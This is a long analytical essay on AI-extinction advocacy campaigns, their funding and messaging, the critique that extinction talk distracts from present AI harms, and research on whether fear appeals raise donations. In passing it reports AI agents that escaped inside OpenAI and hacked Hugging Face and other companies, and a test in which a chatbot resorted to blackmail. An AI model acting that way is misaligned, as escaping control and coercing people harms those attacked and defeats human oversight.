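In November 2026 MIRI and the agency Don't Panic launched a campaign that included a film for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. It lists terms that AI companies have supposedly signed everyone up for, such as "You accept that we don't understand how they work" and "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone". Visitors can add their name, email address and city to a list of people who refuse.

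MIRI documents some of these terms well. It cites the attack on Hugging Face under the term about AI escaping control, and it lists safety pledges that companies made and later dropped under another. Its evidence for "very likely" is weaker. The first item there is the 2023 statement, whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority without saying how likely extinction was. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, and neither has said that AI will very likely kill everyone.

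Some of the criticism came from people who wanted the campaign to work. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, rcc objected that the film tells viewers extinction would be bad, which they already knew, but never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone. One commenter replied that films like *The Terminator* had made the idea familiar and that many people respond better when the emotion comes first and the arguments later. Another thought any advertising was better than none, because silence suggests that few people care. rcc agreed that an emotional appeal was a good idea but thought this one failed to connect the emotion to what MIRI wants to stop.

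### ControlAI and its 125 British lawmakers

ControlAI says it operates as a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. It listed gifts as its main source of income for 2025 in the Bundestag lobby register, where groups that lobby the German parliament declare their finances.

In their appeal to donors, Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would buy roughly a 10 percent chance of an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about a 30 percent chance. The smaller sum would pay for about 18 people to brief Congress and for advertising that would get about two billion views. They say they speak only about extinction, because people who merely dislike AI will settle for weak policies.

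There was little evidence for the odds, which ControlAI's own footnote said came "mostly by gut feeling". When readers on LessWrong complained, one of the authors explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar numbers, and they changed the title. Although the exchange made ControlAI's claim look weaker, it also made the authors look more honest.

The British campaign has more solid numbers. By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after it began, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did the work, and lgonza reports that nearly half of the lawmakers they met who had not already signed later did so. Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that constituents in Britain and the United States had sent more than 160,000 messages through the group's tools.

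The lawmakers signed a statement noting that scientists and company heads have called extinction from AI a global priority, warning that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asking Britain to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. It doesn't call for a ban, so a lawmaker could sign because they want ordinary regulation. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, presents the signatories as supporters of the group's campaign to prevent extinction, beneath a headline about a danger on a par with nuclear war. A critic on LessWrong has accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and "strategic conflation" over existential risk, and Miotti answered that they had talked about it consistently for years. That seems true of ControlAI's own material, but it doesn't show what the 125 lawmakers believe.

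### PauseAI's march and the Future of Life Institute's advertisements

On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. PauseAI UK organized it with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with present harms. Pull the Plug put the turnout at 500. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause.

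When da Rui and Fournes wrote their appeal in mid-2026, the whole PauseAI federation had spent under $600,000 since 2023 and had enough money to last until October. They asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand in every area, including a first round of paid campaigns. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. When it appealed for funds, it had about three months of money left. It had raised about £13,000 from individuals in two months, a rate that would not quite cover its costs.

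PauseAI is more willing than ControlAI to open with a subject other than extinction. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with worries about employment and moves on to catastrophe. Its French chapter held demonstrations in three cities under the slogan and estimates that supporters sent over 1,000 emails to decision-makers. PauseAI sees both dangers as results of the same race between companies. A critic could call the jobs message bait, but the slogan at least makes clear that there is a second subject.

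The Future of Life Institute can spend more than ten times as much on one campaign as PauseAI has spent in its whole existence. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that the institute might spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026) put North Carolina's share at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online ads. The ads there called for "commonsense safety standards" and spoke of relationships, values and work. On its website, in *Protect what's human*, the institute warns more bluntly of "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans" and asks readers to sign up for alerts and tell their family and friends.

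### Who paid the influencers, and for what

Safety groups also pay other people to spread their warnings. The Washington Post investigated the practice in April 2026, in an article The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One group, ControlAI, reached far more people this way. All the videos on its own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science channel, which reached 1.8 million. The Post did not report what ControlAI paid.

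The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a "digital media accelerator" and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, required that 60 percent of their output during the program deal with AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and jobs.

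Under these terms, sponsors more often paid for a topic and an audience than for an opinion. Green took ControlAI's money but told the Post that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without a sponsor. Viewers still deserve to know who paid for a video, because a sponsor can shape what people worry about by choosing the topic.

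Alarming content draws audiences whether or not anyone sponsors it. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about the Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail. The video flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", using a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views. One of ControlAI's collaborations was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which fits poorly with its advice to "just tell the truth".

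### What donations reward

A group that depends on donations has a reason to keep people alarmed, and this can distort what it says even if nobody lies. A researcher there who comes to think the danger is shrinking may wait for better evidence before saying so, or quietly leave, because colleagues could lose their jobs. People who never believed in the danger don't apply. After some years, everyone who remains is sincere, and the group's mistakes are all overestimates of the danger.

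A LessWrong reader asked ControlAI, "What happens if you win?" and wrote that nonprofits tend to respond badly when their problem goes away. ControlAI's side answered that the staff would celebrate, take a long holiday and then help build institutions for living with powerful AI, since a ban would have to be maintained. This is sensible, but it means ControlAI would still need money after reaching its main goal.

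Other documents have the same blind spot. Da Rui and Fournes list five ways in which PauseAI could fail, including violence by people associated with it and taking money from better projects. The list does not include AI turning out to be less dangerous than they think. ControlAI chooses goals it can count, like signatures and public statements by lawmakers, so that even a new graduate can be told to "make it go up". Miotti and colleagues say this keeps staff from fooling themselves about progress. It does so for progress in spreading the warning, but the numbers would rise just as fast if the warning were wrong.

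The groups have a good answer to the charge of greed. MIRI worked on this problem for many years before it got much public attention. Fournes left a career in deep learning and worked for PauseAI for two years without pay. Jeffrey Ladish, who now coaches creators on how to talk about extinction, left Anthropic in 2022, before the company became hugely valuable. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI also counts against the claim that he profits from fear, because MIRI wants to halt the business of Anthropic, in which his foundation reportedly holds stock. This doesn't rule out bias, since someone who gave up a career for a cause may find it harder than a paid publicist to admit that the cause was mistaken.

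They also argue that campaigners are under pressure to soften their warnings. PauseAI UK told donors that there are "large short-term incentives to water down our demands and message". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told the Post that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. A group that only wanted mass support would talk about jobs. But MIRI is funded by a few hundred people, not the general public, and for them and for Moskovitz extinction is the reason to give, so MIRI's unpopular message may also be the one that raises money. The Future of Life Institute, to which Nirit Weiss-Blatt attributed $665 million, needs small gifts least, and its television ads were the mildest of the campaigns. This fits the objection that fundraising rewards starker warnings, although an advertiser addressing ordinary voters would have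 other reasons to be mild.

Some of the groups invite criticism, which a cynical fundraiser would avoid. In 2024 MIRI wrote that it wanted discussions with very technical audiences as a way of "putting ourselves on trial". ControlAI explained where its 10 percent figure came from, which allowed readers to criticize it. PauseAI was less careful. Its press release about the London march quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, but it names no survey. Two months later, the Post reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. Both could be right, since Russell was talking about a future system and the Post about the present, but the press release does not mention the disagreement.

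*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn it against AI. MIRI comes close to this, since it told donors that it needed someone to measure which arguments work. But teachers also check which explanations work, so what matters is whether MIRI keeps the arguments that people understand best or the ones that frighten them most.

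### Telling a biased warning from an accurate one

Sincerity doesn't show that a warning is accurate, because someone who is sincere but biased sounds the same as someone who is accurate. Their mistakes should differ, since a biased person will nearly always be too worried, while an accurate one will sometimes be too worried and sometimes not worried enough.

Critics can point to errors in MIRI's record. One reader of its 2024 strategy wrote that MIRI's old thought experiments had made helpful AI seem very hard to build, and that chatbots then did more or less what people asked. "Let's not pretend that MIRI has a good track record," the reader concluded. Events since then have been more favorable to MIRI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) looked back at the year since the book came out and described AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI,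 reached the internet and hacked other companies. People tend to judge their own books leniently, but anyone can check those incidents.

Neither the chatbots nor the break-ins test the central claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, and if that claim is true, nobody will be alive to confirm it. To make their warnings testable, the groups would have to predict things that happen sooner, with dates and probabilities, such as how often AI agents will escape their test environments in the next year or whether a given safety method will work in stronger models. ControlAI's statement that superintelligent AI "could arrive before 2030" is not such a prediction, because it would not be proved false if superintelligent AI didn't arrive by then.

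One LessWrong reader asked ControlAI for annual reports comparing its past forecasts of cost and success with the results. Such reports would show whether its judgment about lobbying deserves trust, but not its judgment about AI. To test judgment about AI, donors could ask each group to state in advance what evidence would make it lower its estimate of the danger. If that evidence appeared, donors could check whether the group's next appeal for money mentioned it.

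## The view that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms

A person could accept that MIRI and ControlAI are sincere, and possibly right, and still think they take up too much of the limited attention, money and lawmakers' time available. A story about machines killing everyone is more gripping than one about a man the police arrested by mistake, so it gets more of all three. Meanwhile, the companies that tell the story look like humanity's guardians, and the people AI is already hurting have to wait for help.

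### From the pause letter to *The AI Con*

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The linguist Emily Bender uses the phrase for language models because, in her view, they string likely words together without understanding them. Within days, Bender and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the letter. They liked some of its proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Axbom (2023) quoted their warning against being distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor, according to the *Statement from the listed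 authors of Stochastic Parrots* from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru runs.

Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She added that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, who included the Musk Foundation, a major donor. Another researcher, quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, complained that other risks don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, said the letter's focus "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

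That summer an editorial in the journal *Nature* took the same side, telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quoted those words in *Nature and the Machines* to dispute them.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, give the fullest statement of the view in *The AI Con* (2025). The book begins at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think such numbers come from fantasy and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes.

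Bender and Hanna also describe two wrongful arrests in Detroit. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his driver's license photo to footage of a theft that someone else committed. In February 2023 police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours on a similar match, although she was eight months pregnant and the woman in the footage was visibly not. Both are Black, as are most people known to have suffered such false matches. Bender and Hanna's other examples include apps that let students make fake nude pictures of their classmates and a system that the Israeli military used to multiply its targets in Gaza. They call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people from noticing these harms.

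Bender and Hanna claim that the catastrophe is imaginary and that talking about it diverts attention from real victims. Their Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls. The first claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell was chief ethics scientist when she criticized the pause letter. Bender could answer with a principle she and her co-authors stated in 2023, that accountability lies with the builders of these systems. On that principle, the break-in is something OpenAI did to Hugging Face, and so a present harm.

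Bender and Hanna's claim that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms also depends, more than they admit, on their claim that extinction is not a serious possibility. If it is a serious possibility, the lost attention is a drawback to weigh and may be justified.

Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end", since both think all-powerful AI is coming. Hanna added that many of them work in the industry and don't oppose building the technology. Hanna's description fits Anthropic fairly well, but not MIRI or PauseAI, which want AI development to stop.

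### Other versions of the complaint

The AI Now Institute criticizes AI optimists as much as pessimists. Its *The AGI Mythology* calls artificial general intelligence, or AGI, "the argument to end all arguments" because objections to AI's present harms look petty if a machine that can do anything is about to arrive. The institute's *Artificial Power* proposes confronting the power of the companies themselves. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a similar case, and credits Meredith Whittaker, who runs the Signal Foundation, and the scholar Shoshana Zuboff with the point that fear of a machine takeover hides how much economic and computing power a few firms already hold.

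In November 2026 the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, drew a finer distinction between real worries about AI safety and "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute, and pointed to engineers' established methods for assessing risk. The wider left was divided. On 14 September, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was spreading alarm, two left-wing outlets published opposite advice. In The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. In The Nation, Futrelle (2026) told readers in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* to be afraid, and called for aggressive regulation.

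*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan co-wrote, answered the one-sentence extinction statement by asking whether the danger was urgent as well as important. It pointed to the ongoing pandemic, the imminent threat of nuclear war created by the war in Ukraine, and climate change, which the statement did not mention. It argued that if the executives who signed really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centers and hand everything to governments.

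Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a normal technology. People can hold this view without thinking AI is a con, since electricity is also a normal technology and it changed nearly everything. Evidence that AI is powerful therefore weakens Bender and Hanna's position more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which depends on how fast the change comes and how well people can control it.

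### What the view predicts

The claim that extinction talk diverts attention is about cause and effect, so it should have visible consequences.

| Area | What should happen if extinction talk crowds out present harms | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public concern | People who hear extinction warnings worry less about present harms, or do less about them, than similar people who don't hear them | Their concern about present harms holds steady or rises |
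| Philanthropy | Groups that work on present harms receive less than they would have if donors had not taken up extinction | Their income holds up, or the extinction money comes from donors who would never have funded them |
| Law | Where lawmakers take up extinction, they pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms and enforce existing ones less | They keep passing such laws, or the same laws cover both dangers |

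A smaller share is weak evidence for any of these predictions. If worry about lost jobs rises but worry about extinction rises faster, jobs can fall in a ranked list even though nobody cares less about them. Coefficient Giving's large grants for AI safety would show crowding out only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to groups like DAIR, rather than to something unrelated such as malaria nets.

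In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and worked to shape the narrative about what AI does. This supports the complaint that companies get heard first. It doesn't show that talk of extinction was the reason, since industries are also heavily represented at hearings on subjects that don't frighten people.

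Some testimony from the present-harms side also counts against the prediction. The privacy group EPIC (2024) accused the industry of trying to change the subject to "hypothetical future existential risks", but said that the focus was "now squarely on the present". If so, the distraction had failed within a year of the extinction statement. EPIC had a reason to encourage its own side, so this is only weak evidence.

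### The replies

Price and Connelly replied that *Nature*'s editors assumed, "absurdly, that we can't be worried about two things at the same time". They argued that the dangers are connected. For example, if apps designed to be addictive worsen a mental health crisis, society becomes worse at handling every other threat. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold would make its seals fail. Price and Connelly wrote that *Nature* could not have the expertise to rule out a far larger disaster.

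Connelly directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price had been its academic director, so they were defending their own field. Their argument about disasters is still good. Their argument that people can worry about two things at once is weaker, because the complaint was about limited resources, such as the time of a senator's staff or a foundation's money.

A better reply is that one rule can address both dangers. The subtitle of Brauner and Chan's essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) suggested that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Liability is one way this might work. If a developer has to pay for the damage its system does, it has a reason to test for failures before release, whether the failure is a false arrest or an agent that breaks into another company. PauseAI UK has campaigned for a British AI liability bill and told supporters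 that the bill is the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

The two camps agree only in part. Lawsuits can't compensate anyone after an extinction, so people who expect one want to ban certain systems from being built, but such a ban would not have helped Robert Williams. The camps also disagree about data center moratoriums.

People may also come to worry about extinction and present harms together, since someone who learns to distrust AI companies over one danger might listen more readily to complaints about another. The people who marched in London in February 2026 seem to have worried about both, but marchers are unusual, so researchers have also run experiments on ordinary people.

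### The march in London

Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson in late 2025. She told Transformer, in *Scream if you want to move slower!*, that both sides had good points and that the two concerns "don't have to be played out against each other". Her group then organized the march with PauseAI UK, which describes the two camps as "historically opposed" and says they turned out in equal numbers.

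Each group kept its own demand. Pull the Plug used its supporters' sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, to ask the government to pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. The form did not mention extinction or a pause. PauseAI used a separate page to warn of human extinction and demand a pause. That page was titled "March Against the Machines" in a version with 24 sign-ups and "AI Safety March" in a version with 92.

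PauseAI and Pull the Plug each gave up some control of the march. PauseAI shared its platform with speakers on other subjects, such as Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices and who hardly mentioned AI. Transformer found that protesters often talked about data centers and water. The march ended in small-group discussions modeled on citizens' assemblies, which Pull the Plug favors. Pull the Plug marched in an event that PauseAI presented to the press as a demand for a pause. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who had marched wrote, "We were asking for a pause." She also put the crowd in the thousands, which no other count supports.

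PauseAI UK used the joint turnout in a fundraising appeal. It told potential donors that attendance at its protests was doubling roughly every seven months, but a commenter pointed out that only about 150 of the marchers had come through PauseAI, which made the trend much less clear. PauseAI UK also said that it concentrates on future AI because it considers those risks the most severe. It called job losses and autonomous weapons important in their own right, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". Members of Pull the Plug might reasonably object to being treated as a means to that end.

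### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

A few days later, on 4 March, a much broader American coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute that supporters had drafted the declaration in workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, ControlAI and PauseAI. Individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader and the head of MIRI. The names at the top of the list matter more than its length, because it also contains a travel website and a home builder, and some entries appear twice.

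The safety groups accepted a text of 33 principles in which the word "extinction" does not appear. This was a concession from ControlAI, which says it speaks only about extinction. In return, they got a principle that would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories who care mainly about children or jobs therefore also endorsed a ban on something that Bender and Hanna consider a fantasy. Whittaker signed too, although *Humanity in the Age of AI* cites her as a critic of the takeover story.

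Several principles would serve both camps, including developer liability, independent oversight and a duty to be honest about what a system can do. Others address present harms, for example by calling for tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. But none of the 33 principles mentions racial bias, facial recognition or data centers, perhaps because a coalition that includes both Bannon and Nader could not have agreed on them. The harms that open *The AI Con* are largely missing from the document meant to unite the two sides, and neither AI Now nor DAIR is on its list of organizations.

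Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The Future of Life Institute, which had written the pause letter three years earlier, ran the coalition's publicity and polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles (Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026)). The poll asked them to choose between opposing statements. 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe and 73 percent wanted children protected from manipulative AI, according to the results on the declaration's website. The website sends visitors who want to join the movement to the sign-up page for "Protect What's Human", the institute's own advertising campaign, so their contact details go to the safety side of the coalition.

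## Whether fear makes people donate

Critics who say the fear of AI is manufactured assume that fear makes people act, and so do the safety groups that pay to spread warnings. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, driving and disease. Far fewer researchers have tested whether fear makes people give money, and they found smaller effects than one might expect from the tone of political emails.

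### When a frightening message fails

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) set out a theory, the extended parallel process model, of why some frightening messages change what people do while others make them avoid the subject. According to the theory, a person who hears a warning makes up to two judgments. The first is how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the warning. In 1988 American officials urged some 80 million households to test for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, partly because they assumed their own home had a lower level than average.

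People who do feel threatened then judge whether they can do anything about the threat. Witte calls this judgment perceived efficacy. It combines the belief that an action works with the belief that one can carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will use sunscreen. Someone who thinks it is already too late will try to control the fear instead of the danger, by not thinking about cancer, playing it down, or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

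Witte's "critical point" is the moment when the threat starts to seem bigger than the person's ability to deal with it. A more frightening message works better up to that point but drives people away beyond it. A writer who makes each warning slightly worse than the last could therefore see steady gains and then a sudden drop.

Witte put nuclear accidents among the hazards that people dread, understand poorly and feel unable to control. Extinction from AI surely belongs in the same group. After Chernobyl, a poll near two French nuclear power stations found that 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect them in one. Witte took this as a sign that the authorities had addressed the wrong concern by repeating that their reactors were safe.

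Asking for money adds a difficulty, because donors don't avert the danger themselves. They have to believe that the group can do something about it and that their small gift will make a difference to the group. Justice Democrats addressed both doubts by tying its $5 request to a television ad, and Bernie Sanders did so by saying what $40,000 could do for a small campaign. ControlAI asks for a few minutes rather than money. Anyone can email a lawmaker, but it is harder to believe that the email will help prevent human extinction. ControlAI partly addresses that doubt with its count of 125 British lawmakers.

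The theory also suggests that some people may dismiss AI warnings as manipulation because they are frightened and see nothing they can do. They could still be right, since a warning can be manipulative even if someone rejects it to feel better.

### What 127 articles found

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled the experiments on frightening messages up to February 2015. The 127 articles they found covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. For each sample, they calculated how much further the frightened group had moved than the comparison group toward what the message recommended, in attitudes, intentions or behavior, and divided that difference by the spread of the answers.

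The average effect was 0.29 on this scale, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35, which psychologists would call small to moderate. This means the average person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the people who did not. The effect varied a great deal between experiments, but Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find any kind of message, audience or request for which fear reliably backfired.

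This only partly supports Witte. Messages that told people what to do and assured them that it would work had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages that did not. Frightening people without offering a solution still persuaded them a little, whereas a strict reading of the theory predicts that it would drive them away. The analysis also did not find the sudden drop. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, which suggests that making an appeal more alarming may not raise more money.

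The average may not apply to political fundraising, because 202 of the samples concerned health and only 43 did not. The effect was about the same in both groups, but the subjects Tannenbaum and colleagues list, such as dental hygiene, driving and smoking, do not include political giving. More than half of the samples consisted of university students. The effect was 0.34 in student samples and 0.14 in samples from the general population, although the margins of error overlap.

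Most samples also measured attitudes or intentions, which people can report without giving any money. Messages that stressed only how terrible a danger was changed both attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behavior may have been zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did change behavior. People already see extinction as severe, so campaigns about it have to persuade them that it could happen to them, and soon.

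Fear worked about twice as well when the message recommended something people do once, like getting a vaccination, as when it recommended something they must keep doing, like exercising. A first donation is a single act, but political fundraisers usually want repeated donations and will probably ask a new donor again within days.

### Letters about abortion

In *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, Miller and Krosnick (2004) measured actual donations. With the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion-rights group, they mailed letters to 9,000 women who were registered Democrats but not NARAL members. Every letter asked for a contribution and a signature on a postcard to President Clinton. A randomly chosen third of the women received a letter that also said powerful members of Congress were working to outlaw nearly all abortions. Another third received one that said powerful members were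 working to remove restrictions on abortion, and the rest received one that mentioned neither.

About 7,700 of the letters reached an address, and these were the results:

| Letter | Women who gave money | Women who returned the postcard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 6 | 28 |
| Threat | 11 | 23 |
| Opportunity | 10 | 39 |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased gifts and opportunity did not. Their earlier work on the environment and gun control pointed the same way, but this experiment is weak evidence. The threatening letter brought in 11 gifts, the hopeful letter 10, and the plain letter 6. If the threatening and plain letters had worked equally well, chance alone would have produced a split at least this favorable to the threatening letter about one time in six. The plain letter was also alarming, since it began by warning that safe abortions were harder to get than at any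 time since *Roe v. Wade*, so the experiment compared a more threatening letter with a less threatening one.

The hopeful letter produced the most signed postcards and the threatening letter the fewest, so a fundraiser counting gifts would have chosen a different letter from an organizer counting signatures. Miller and Krosnick suggest that people under threat prefer to pay a professional group to fight for them, while people who see a chance of winning think a friendly president can finish the job. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is a guess. But AI campaigns often ask for signatures and money in the same email, as MoveOn did, and the tone that works best for one may not work best for the other.

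These women lived where NARAL already had the most members, and the group had asked them for money many times. Miller and Krosnick thought repeated warnings might have numbed them, an effect they call "threat fatigue". They proposed that threats might help a group win new members but not keep them active, and left that idea for others to test.

Later field experiments have not found that negative messages work better than positive ones. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson ran four such experiments for *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?*, three of which used phone calls to recruit people to contact elected officials. Callers described the same kind of proposal in terms of what people stood to lose or gain. The researchers found little evidence that describing losses moved more people to act, although laboratory experiments had suggested it would. They point out that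 laboratory experiments often measure intentions, which predict actions poorly.

### Taking a larger share of the same money

Even when a negative appeal works, it may draw money away from another cause. For *The influence of competing organisational appeals on individual donations*, Klar and Piston (2015) recruited voters leaving the polls on election day in 2012, in one congressional district in Illinois and one in Michigan. They gave participants money to keep or donate to either a children's charity or a political group that matched their party. Some participants saw an emotional negative appeal for one of the organizations, and some saw one for each.

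An appeal for one organization raised that organization's share of donations but not the total. When both organizations made negative appeals, the effects canceled out. Klar and Piston's participants donated from a small sum they had just been given, and people may respond differently when giving their own money. If the result holds for real fundraising emails, though, a group gains by using fear as long as its rivals don't, and loses money if it stops while they continue, so every group could end up using fear even if none is especially cynical.

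The same could happen with appeals about AI. Alarm about super PACs could bring Alex Bores money that his donors would otherwise have given to another Democrat. A good fundraising day for his campaign would then show that the appeal had redirected donations, not that AI had brought new money into politics.

### Anger may matter more than fear

A fear appeal can make people angry as well as afraid, and researchers often don't check which. Only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled included a measure of fear. In *Election night's alright for fighting*, Valentino, Brader and colleagues (2011) asked people to write about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, then asked how willing they were to take part in politics. Anger mobilized people more than anxiety or enthusiasm did. Surveys of American voters from 1980 to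 2008 showed the same pattern, though that could be because people who are already active get angry more easily.

The paper *Emotions, Campaigns, and Political Participation* tested anger, sadness, fear and enthusiasm in campaign ads and found that anger raised people's intentions to take part in politics.

A passing emotion should matter more for donations than for votes, because an angry reader can give within a minute of opening an email. According to the Journal of Politics Blog's *Which Feelings Make Us Vote?*, elections come on fixed dates, often months after whatever upset people, and voting is partly a habit.

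People need someone to blame to be angry, which may explain why AI donation emails so often feature billionaires and super PACs. The idea of AI killing everyone is frightening, but most people aren't angry at the AI. Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz are identifiable opponents who are spending money now, and a rival's donation can plausibly be used against them. Safety groups do blame the heads of AI companies, but they also need some of those people to support a pause, which limits how angry they can make their supporters. PauseAI's marchers in London, for example, asked the company heads for a public statement.

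### Two climate studies from 2026

Like AI campaigners, climate campaigners warn of a huge danger that most people can't do much about alone, and they have been doing it for longer. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with Extinction Rebellion to show different Facebook ads to more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff in the week before a local talk. The ads either politely invited people or told them to come, and showed protests, diverse groups of people or effects of climate change such as floods. The researchers counted clicks on the link.

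LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase public engagement* (2026) reports that ads phrased as commands got more clicks than polite ones, and did best with pictures of climate damage. In focus groups beforehand, people had said they preferred a polite request. This mismatch is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask which appeal people like.

The trial showed that polite ads did less well than blunt ones. Shreedhar went further and told LSE that "Asking nicely backfires," but the trial can't show that, because every user saw some version of the ad and nobody could tell how many people would have looked for the talk without one. The effect also varied by city and was strongest in Birmingham and weakest in Cardiff. A click takes very little effort, and it doesn't show whether the person came to Extinction Rebellion's talk, still less whether they would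 have paid for it.

In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) measured how much money people gave to a climate charity. They recruited 2,000 adults in Britain and analyzed 1,907, after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Participants could each earn up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers. They then read a short news report about climate activists, which described either a moderate or a radical protest in a neutral or critical tone. Finally, they chose how much of their earnings to donate.

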